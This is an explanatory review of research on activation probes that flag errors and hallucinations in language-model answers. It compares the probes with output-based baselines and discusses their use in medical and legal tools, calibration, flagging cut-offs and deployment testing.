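Even 0.0387 may overstate how much the probe adds. The text classifiers use only words and short strings of characters, so they can't detect when an explanation contradicts itself. The probe might add less to a language model trained to find errors in Llama's explanations. In Kirin's experiment on logic questions, such a model did about as well as the probe.

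A weak baseline can inflate the gain from hidden states. On multiple choice, removing the generation block lowered Qwen's output baseline to 0.5684 and raised the gain to 0.2567, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251. Stacking can also weaken a baseline slightly. Qwen's generation block alone scored 0.8256, a little more than all five blocks together, so the probe's gain is 0.029 over the five blocks but 0.023 over the generation block alone.

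The form of the probe mattered on multiple choice, where a small neural network added only 0.0045 and the interval included zero. On recall, the researchers had Qwen read a separate statement that each identifier was in the catalogue, then trained the probe on the resulting activations. The probe's AUROC on its own rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but its conditional gain was still only 0.0043.

### Why the recall result is a special case

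For Qwen, the identifier block alone reached 0.9826 on the recall task. Whether an identifier exists depends only on the identifier, and the same identifiers kept appearing in answers to different prompts. The data split kept each prompt's answers together, but an identifier could still occur in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could learn which identifiers were invented and recognise them later. In practice nobody needs a classifier, since looking up the identifier in the catalogue gives the exact label.

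For most recalled facts, the answer alone reveals much less about whether it is correct. The year 1943 is a wrong answer to "What year was Thabo Mbeki born?" but a right answer to many other questions, so a list of known bad answers would be of little use. Even in cybersecurity, the identifier alone would probably be a much weaker signal if the labels recorded whether it matched the description. The gain of 0.0016 therefore shows that activations add little when the output almost gives away the label, but this may not hold for recall errors in general.

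Li and colleagues wanted to test the detector on identifiers it had never seen, but when they linked all the answers that shared a prompt or an identifier, 99.2 per cent formed one connected group that they couldn't divide between training and testing. They also split the identifiers into five sets and tested on each in turn, recalculating labels and activations from the identifiers in that set. The output baseline fell to 0.8094 and the conditional gain rose to 0.0285. The researchers treat this as a different task, so it doesn't replace the missing test, but it suggests that the gain in the main result was very small because the baseline was nearly perfect.

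### Errors about facts in the prompt

Some errors occur when the model only has to find a fact in the prompt, which takes no recall and little reasoning. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests this with an artificial task. The prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words and adds 64 random tokens as a distraction, and the model must give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs change every time, so stored knowledge doesn't help.

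The researchers trained a linear probe to read the correct word from the activations at the end of the prompt. They tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. On questions that a model got wrong, the probe found the correct word about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight words in the prompt. This average excludes two models that made too few mistakes.

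To detect errors, they compared the probe's word with the model's. If p is the probe's confidence in its own word, the score is

c = p if the two words agree, and c = −p if they differ

Suppose the prompt pairs "pilot" with "wait", the model answers "sing", and the probe reads "wait" with a confidence of 0.9. The score is −0.9, which marks a likely error. The score needs the sign because a probe that confidently reads the right word may be evidence against the model's answer. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was only 0.003 AUROC better than the model's own.

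The comparison is similar to the one Sun and colleagues made between two digit probes, except that only one side comes from activations. Its average lead over three output-side signals was:

| Output-side signal | Lead in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the scores of the model's two leading words | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement between 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
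| Entropy of the probabilities over all the action words | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Ravulapalli and colleagues call the first signal the model's self-confidence. They derived it from the model's scores for each word, not by asking the model to state its confidence.

Entropy is the hardest of the three to beat, and the interval for the disagreement score's lead over it includes zero. The disagreement score was better on nine models and worse on seven, with differences ranging from 0.205 on OPT-1.3B to −0.133 on Pythia-410M. On Pythia-410M, the probe did worse than guessing at finding the right word on failed questions, so it provided no useful comparison with the model's answer. The lead over sampling is also less impressive than it looks, because the 16 samples came from the same probabilities used to calculate entropy and so give only a rough estimate of information that was already available.

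The researchers compared the detectors side by side and never combined them, so these leads are not conditional gains. Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch different errors, as in the invented example with probe B. The probe supplies a specific alternative answer and entropy does not, so the gain from adding the probe to entropy might exceed 0.025, but only a test of the two combined would show whether it does.

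Having a specific alternative from the probe also made correction possible. In a version with six pairs, the researchers pushed the activations towards the probe's word whenever it differed from the model's. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, though two of the gains were 2 points or less. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected far fewer errors. The error direction that Yuan and colleagues used for steering contained no information about which answer was right, which may be one reason their steering failed.

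### A signal computed after the answer

The strongest case for reading activations is that they may contain an evaluation of the answer that the model computes only after writing it. Token probabilities reflect how the model chose each word. At the token after the answer, the model can attend to the whole answer and evaluate how well it fits the question.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this idea mainly on Gemma 3 27B, with 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma answered each question and chose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It then received the question and its answer in a new prompt, judged whether the answer was correct (yes or no), and finally gave a second answer. The probe read the activations at the line break just after the first answer in the new prompt, before the request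 to check it.

The researchers trained probes to predict what Gemma would do next and compared them with a combination of output-side signals. "Verdict" means the yes-or-no reply:

| Predicted outcome | Output | Output + probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.983 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.948 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.931 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.605 |

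In the second row, which covers only wrong answers, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens barely predicted the verdict (AUROC 0.530), while stated confidence reached 0.703. The activations contained much more information about which errors Gemma would admit. Word frequencies and text length reached only 0.564 across all the answers, so the probe wasn't simply recognising certain kinds of question.

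However, a probe that predicts Gemma's verdict doesn't necessarily detect errors. Gemma accepted 98 per cent of its right answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Flagging every answer it rejected would catch 32 per cent of errors and wrongly flag 2 per cent of right answers, which gives an AUROC of

½ × (1 + 0.32 − 0.02) = 0.65

Token log-probabilities were better than this at predicting whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.76, and stated confidence reached 0.74. The probe's graded score may rank answers better than a yes or no, but its 0.983 isn't comparable with the error-detection scores of Li and colleagues. The verdict is also an output-side signal, since software can get it by asking the model for one more letter.

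The last two rows are more informative because their baselines include how strongly Gemma favoured yes or no. The probe improved predictions of whether Gemma would change a wrong answer by 0.030. For predicting whether the change would succeed, the combined baseline did slightly worse than chance, so the best single signal, at 0.531, is a fairer comparison. The probe beats that signal by about 0.07, but its AUROC of 0.605 is too low to be very useful.

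Another test comes closest to measuring the conditional gain for correctness. The researchers predicted whether Gemma's second answer would be right from its token probabilities, stated confidence and verdict, and from the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. That share is a strong measure of how reliably Gemma recalled the fact, but a detector in practice wouldn't have the reference answer needed to calculate it. Adding the probe raised AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the probe measures more than question difficulty.

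Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma uses the signal when it checks an answer. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones with

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers accepted)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that Gemma accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other answers reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, at layer 30, brought it back to 0.89. Disrupting only the line break had no effect, apparently because the answer's last token carries much of the same information. This is good evidence that the signal can affect the verdict, which is more than most probe experiments establish. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

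An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), looked at the same position. It found that activations after the answer explained 38 per cent of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10 per cent. Stated confidence therefore isn't just a report of token probabilities. But in that experiment too, average token log-probability predicted whether the answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71. The activations may contain a separate judgement of the answer that is no more accurate.

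### When a probe can replace other signals

A probe that adds little to the output signals may still be useful if it takes less computation than they do. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, the probe alone scored 0.8292, while the full output baseline, which used six responses per question, scored 0.8198. Across the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on HaluBench, a linear probe averaged 0.879, and a consistency check that needed ten extra responses averaged 0.557.

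The probe scored much lower than the output baseline on the identifier task, so replacing the baseline with it would be a mistake, especially since a catalogue lookup is exact and takes less computation. Software that already samples several answers can also take a majority vote, which beat probe selection in the mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Token probabilities usually take no extra computation when the developer runs the model, so they belong in the baseline even when repeated sampling would take too much.

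## Error flags in medical, legal and other knowledge-heavy tools

Medical and legal questions usually require reasoning as well as recall. A doctor choosing a drug, for example, has to remember its side effects and work out whether they matter for the patient. Researchers have tested activation probes on such questions mainly with multiple-choice exams. None of the medical and legal experiments discussed here took place in a deployed product or measured how error flags affect users' decisions.

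### Recall and reasoning in medical exams

MedQA, a common medical test set, contains patient cases from US licensing exams. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, sorted 34,532 wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to MedQA questions. About 22 per cent contained a factual error, and 35 per cent had the facts right but the logic wrong. Another 31 per cent were on questions the model usually got right (in at least six of ten attempts). The rest were unclear. The split between factual and logical errors is approximate, because a language model made it and two medical students agreed only moderately on which errors were which.

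A detector for MedQA therefore has to catch both kinds of error. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tested the same models on trivia, word problems and MedQA, using the models' own answers. They compared a linear probe with a version that also learns a few extra vectors and inserts them into the model's input. The extra vectors change the activations so that errors are easier to detect, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe, then that of the extended version:

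| Model | TriviaQA (recall) | GSM8K (reasoning) | MedQA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

The smallest model probably guesses on most of MedQA, and a lucky guess looks much like an unlucky one.

Mrykhin and Malykh also trained detectors on two of the sets and tested them on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. A linear probe trained on trivia and word problems scored 0.51 on MedQA, and the extra vectors raised this only to 0.53. Combining a recall set with a reasoning set did not produce a detector for questions that need both. Probes trained on MedQA itself found a signal in the two larger Qwen3 models, so the combined detector probably failed because what it learned did not transfer to MedQA.

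### Scores from mixed test sets

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 for four models, three of them trained further on medical text. Its dataset combines MedQA, MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance questions) and two versions of PubMedQA, whose questions come with a research abstract.

Error rates differed enormously between these sets. Meditron-7B got 74 per cent of MedQA wrong but only 5 per cent of the automatically generated PubMedQA questions. A probe could therefore score well on the combined data just by recognising where a question came from. To see how well, suppose a detector ignores the question and uses its dataset's overall error rate as the score. The published counts are enough to calculate this detector's AUROC, in the "dataset only" column:

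| Model | Probe, all sets combined | Dataset only | Probe, MedQA | Probe, MedMCQA | Probe, expert-labelled PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the combined score is barely higher than the dataset alone would give, and the probes do only a little better than chance on the exams. The evidence is much stronger for Llama, the one general-purpose model. The baselines are also hard to interpret. Token probability scored 0.27 on PMC-LLaMA, so with its sign flipped it would score 0.73, close to the probe's score.

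Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used a stricter design. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, then asked the model whether the answer was medically correct. Recognising hard questions gives a probe no advantage here, because every question appears with both answers. Four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters reached an average AUROC of 0.775. The researchers then changed one aspect of the test at a time:

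| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing style (patient, clinical note or casual) | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes scored only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of MedQA made no difference, so their layout is not the cause. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how exam writers construct the wrong options, but they reached this explanation by elimination. On 84 questions that the public had posted online, the two larger models scored about 0.7 and the two smaller ones 0.54 and 0.61.

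For the larger models, the probability of "yes" was about as informative as the probe, matching it on Llama-3-8B and coming within 0.01 of it on Qwen2.5-7B. The probe beat token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31, but entropy is a poor baseline for yes-or-no replies because a confident "no" has as little entropy as a confident "yes". Li and colleagues also found that activations added only a little to a strong output baseline.

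### Probes that answer the clinical question

Some probes predict the right answer to a case rather than whether the model is wrong. Software could flag cases where the probe's answer differs from the model's.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B to find urgent cases among 400 patient descriptions. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.982, while the model identified only 45 per cent of the urgent cases. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour. Subtracting one figure from the other isn't meaningful, because AUROC measures ranking over all cut-offs, while 45 per cent is the share of urgent cases caught at one cut-off.

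The data also made the task easier. A physician wrote 200 of the descriptions, and 132 of those were urgent. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were urgent. A classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.83 without any medical judgement, just by separating the physician's descriptions from the real messages. Testing the probe on the real messages alone would be more informative, though 12 urgent cases are too few for a precise result.

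Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed cases by steering. Their best setting corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 urgent cases it had caught before. These counts cover only urgent cases, so steering that made the model call every case urgent would score well on them.

Where a probe reads activations matters here, as it does for error probes. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), probes reading activations from the case description identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 or more in three models. At the token where the model gives its decision, AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.88 in two of the models and near 0.5 in the third, a Qwen model.

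*MedProb* (2026) gives examples from medical images. In one, the model described a tissue sample's lobed shape and bluish colour correctly, took them as signs of a cartilage tumour and wrongly answered "yes". A probe on layer 16 gave the right answer, "no". The researchers chose these examples because the probe succeeded, so they don't show how often the probe would overrule a correct answer.

### Answers based on supplied documents

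Many professional tools search for documents first and give them to the model with the question. This reduces the need for recall, but the model may misread a document or add something that isn't in it, and the document itself may be wrong or out of date.

Probes trained on recalled answers may miss errors on other kinds of questions. In experiments by Vankadaru and colleagues, a Llama probe trained on MedQA scored 0.82 on MedMCQA but only 0.61 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions. A probe trained on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions scored 0.54 on MedQA and 0.56 on MedMCQA.

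In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an "observer" model reads a supplied document and an answer that another model wrote, and a linear probe on the observer's activations estimates whether the answer contains anything the document doesn't support. On RAGTruth, a general set of such answers, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 across four observers, while asking the same observers directly gave only 0.42 to 0.73. The probes did worst on summaries, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84, which is a concern for anyone planning to check summaries of patient records.

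These labels record whether the document supports the answer, so an answer that repeats a false statement from the document counts as correct. A tool that retrieves outdated drug guidance would need a separate check on its sources.

### What an unflagged answer means

In an invented example, a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Its probe flags 40 of the wrong answers (80 per cent) and 190 of the right ones (20 per cent). Only 17 per cent of the flags are correct, but the unflagged answers look fairly safe, since just 10 of the 770 are wrong.

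Now suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are associated hallucinations, and that the probe flags these no more often than it flags correct answers. It then catches 20 of the other 25 errors but only 5 of the associated hallucinations.

| | Probe flags 80% of all errors | Half the errors are associated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 230 | 215 |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 40 (17%) | 25 (12%) |
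| Unflagged answers | 770 | 785 |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 10 (1.3%) | 25 (3.2%) |

A user who expects the error rate in the first column will find more than twice as many errors among the unflagged answers. Associated errors make up 2.5 per cent of unflagged answers, the same share as among all answers, so the absence of a flag gives no reassurance about them.

Users who trust unflagged answers too much can miss more errors than they would without the probe. Suppose a clinician used to check 800 of 1,000 answers, chosen at random, and so caught about 40 of the 50 errors. If she now checks only the 215 flagged answers, she catches 25 errors and misses 25, compared with about 10 missed before.

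The example describes a worse case than Cheang and colleagues found. In their results, associated errors made up 29 per cent of errors even on the most popular subjects, and their probe flagged associated errors somewhat more often than right answers.

### Error rates and cut-offs

If a share π of answers are wrong, and the probe flags a share T of the wrong answers and a share F of the right ones, the share of flags that are correct is

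πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Researchers often test on sets with many errors, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in a tool that makes few errors. Vankadaru and colleagues report that 47 per cent of flags on Llama were correct when the cut-off was set to catch 80 per cent of errors. Since 21 per cent of Llama's answers were wrong, about 24 per cent of its correct answers must have been flagged too. If only 5 per cent of answers were wrong and both rates stayed the same, 15 per cent of the flags would be correct.

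The same effect probably explains a weak result in *Grounding Probes*. About 35 per cent of all answers contained an unsupported statement, but the rate was near 10 per cent for two of the models that wrote them. On those two models' answers, the probe's F1 score was only about 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of flags that are correct. The probe in the example above would have an F1 of 0.74 at an error rate of 35 per cent and 0.44 at 10 per cent, even though it would be equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones at both rates.

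The best cut-off for flagging an answer depends on how the harm from a missed error compares with the effort of checking. If a check takes effort c and always finds the error, and a missed error does harm L, measured on the same scale, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above c/L. For example, if a missed error is 20 times as bad as a check, it is worth checking any answer with more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

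This rule needs scores that work as probabilities, but probe scores often don't. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.34. Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores by fitting a simple curve to labelled answers, reduced the gap to 0.14. For one model, the best cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

Half the answers in those tests were wrong, so even perfectly calibrated scores would be too high for a tool that makes fewer mistakes. A developer can correct for this by multiplying the odds of an error by the new odds and dividing by the old:

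(0.05 / 0.95) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 1/19

When corrected for an error rate of 5 per cent, a score of 0.5 becomes a 5 per cent chance of error, and a score of 0.9 becomes a 32 per cent chance. The correction works only if the tool makes the same kinds of mistakes as those in the test data and only the overall error rate differs.

### Declining to answer

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the answer. Liu tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,273 MedQA questions, using a probe at the end of the model's chain of thought. The probe's AUROC was 0.61, compared with 0.57 for the best uncertainty measure computed from the same single answer. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.64, but the changed prompt also lowered the model's accuracy by almost 6 points.

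When the model withheld the 40 per cent of answers with the worst probe scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 per cent. Of every 1,000 answers, it withheld about 166 wrong ones and 234 right ones. Majority voting over ten answers reached 72.7 per cent without withholding any, but took ten times the computation. A tool that has the computing power to sample several answers should probably use voting first and the probe afterwards, if at all.

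### Retrieving a source

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* describes a system that looks up evidence when a probe flags a step, then has the model rewrite that step. On MedMCQA, the probe's AUROC for wrong steps was 0.74 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for the best measure based on token probabilities.

The table shows Qwen's accuracy, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. JAMA is a set of difficult cases from a medical journal, and the last three rows are parts of MMLU-Pro.

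| Questions | No search | Search at every step | Search when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 57.0% | 85.3% (5.1) | 81.7% (2.8) |
| JAMA | 50.3% | 53.9% (4.4) | 58.8% (3.0) |
| Health | 57.2% | 65.3% (5.3) | 63.1% (2.6) |
| Biology | 72.5% | 72.8% (5.5) | 76.4% (2.6) |
| Law | 28.5% | 40.0% (4.5) | 42.2% (2.4) |

The law result is interesting because the researchers had trained the probe only on medical questions. But the multiple-choice law test measures the accuracy of the final answers, not how well the probe found legal errors. The model also still got 58 per cent of the questions wrong, so it is far from useful for legal work.

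The paper's headline figure of 72 per cent fewer searches matches its result for Llama on the four medical datasets. With Qwen, the reduction was 46 per cent.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the collection of facts being searched, which GPT-5.1, a far stronger model, wrote in advance for each test. A hospital's own documents may help less. The choice of probe made a smaller difference. Qwen scored 77.3 per cent on MedMCQA with another activation probe as the trigger and the evidence placed just before the flagged step, compared with 77.0 for PULSE. Searching at the same number of randomly chosen steps would show how much either probe contributes.

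False alarms do less harm when a flag triggers a search than when it causes an answer to be withheld. About half of the steps that the probe flagged in Qwen's MedMCQA answers were correct, yet accuracy rose sharply. But searches can still do harm. SeaKR, an earlier method that also uses activations to decide when to search, lowered Qwen's accuracy on the biology questions from 72.5 to 63.9 per cent.

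### Sending answers to a person

A person can judge cases that no database covers, but only a limited number of them, so false alarms matter more when a person reviews the flags. Checkers that read only the text also raise false alarms. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 checked individual claims in long medical answers, some with planted errors. For wrong doses, thresholds and treatments, it flagged 73 to 97 per cent of the planted errors that it had extracted as claims, but also 53 to 61 per cent of the original claims that the errors had replaced. A few of the originals may have been wrong, but a doctor would soon stop reading warnings that were so often false.

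Longer answers tend to collect more false flags. Obeso and colleagues' entity probes did well on medical answers in HealthBench, but those answers contained more than 30 claims each. Even a probe that wrongly flags only a tenth of true claims would put about three false flags on an answer of that length. A tool could show flags only for the few highest-scoring claims, or only for doses and other details where a mistake could injure someone.

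These experiments don't show what a doctor or lawyer would do with the flags. A trial would need to compare professionals' final decisions with and without the flags, and count both the errors they caught and the errors they accepted in unflagged answers.

### Access, updates and local testing

A probe needs activations, so a hospital or law firm that rents a closed model can't attach one itself, but it can use an observer model to check the answers. Mrykhin and Malykh had Qwen3 and Gemma models score each other's trivia answers, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best detector regardless of which model had written the answer. The observer has to process every answer, which takes more computation than probing the model that wrote it. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe on the writing model took between 1 and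 7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.3 seconds.

An observer also makes it easier to replace the model that writes the answers, because the observer's activations for any given text stay the same. The developer still needs to recheck the cut-off, since the new model may make different or fewer mistakes. Nabi found that further training can change the best direction, so a probe on the writing model itself may need retraining.

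A change in sampling settings alone may weaken a probe. Liu's probe had an AUROC of 0.72 on held-out answers sampled with considerable randomness, but 0.61 on test answers generated with very little. Liu attributes most of the drop to this difference in randomness.

Published scores are a poor guide to how well a probe will work on a particular tool's questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors failed to generalize even between similar question-answering tasks, and that complex detectors had no clear advantage over linear probes. Performance also varies between medical specialties. Mishra and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.71 for rheumatology and 0.86 for nephrology across the conditions they tested. Their probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones in all 16 combinations of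 model and writing style. This fits the finding that errors about popular subjects are harder to detect, although the wrong answers in this study were exam writers' options or rewrites of them.

A developer should therefore test each type of question separately and include unflagged answers, where the harmful mistakes are. This takes many labelled answers. In the example with 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 unflagged ones would contain about one error if the probe worked equally well on all errors and about three if half of them were associated, so a sample of that size is too small to tell the two cases apart. If a reviewer checks 300 unflagged answers of one type and finds no errors, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate for such answers is below 1 per cent.
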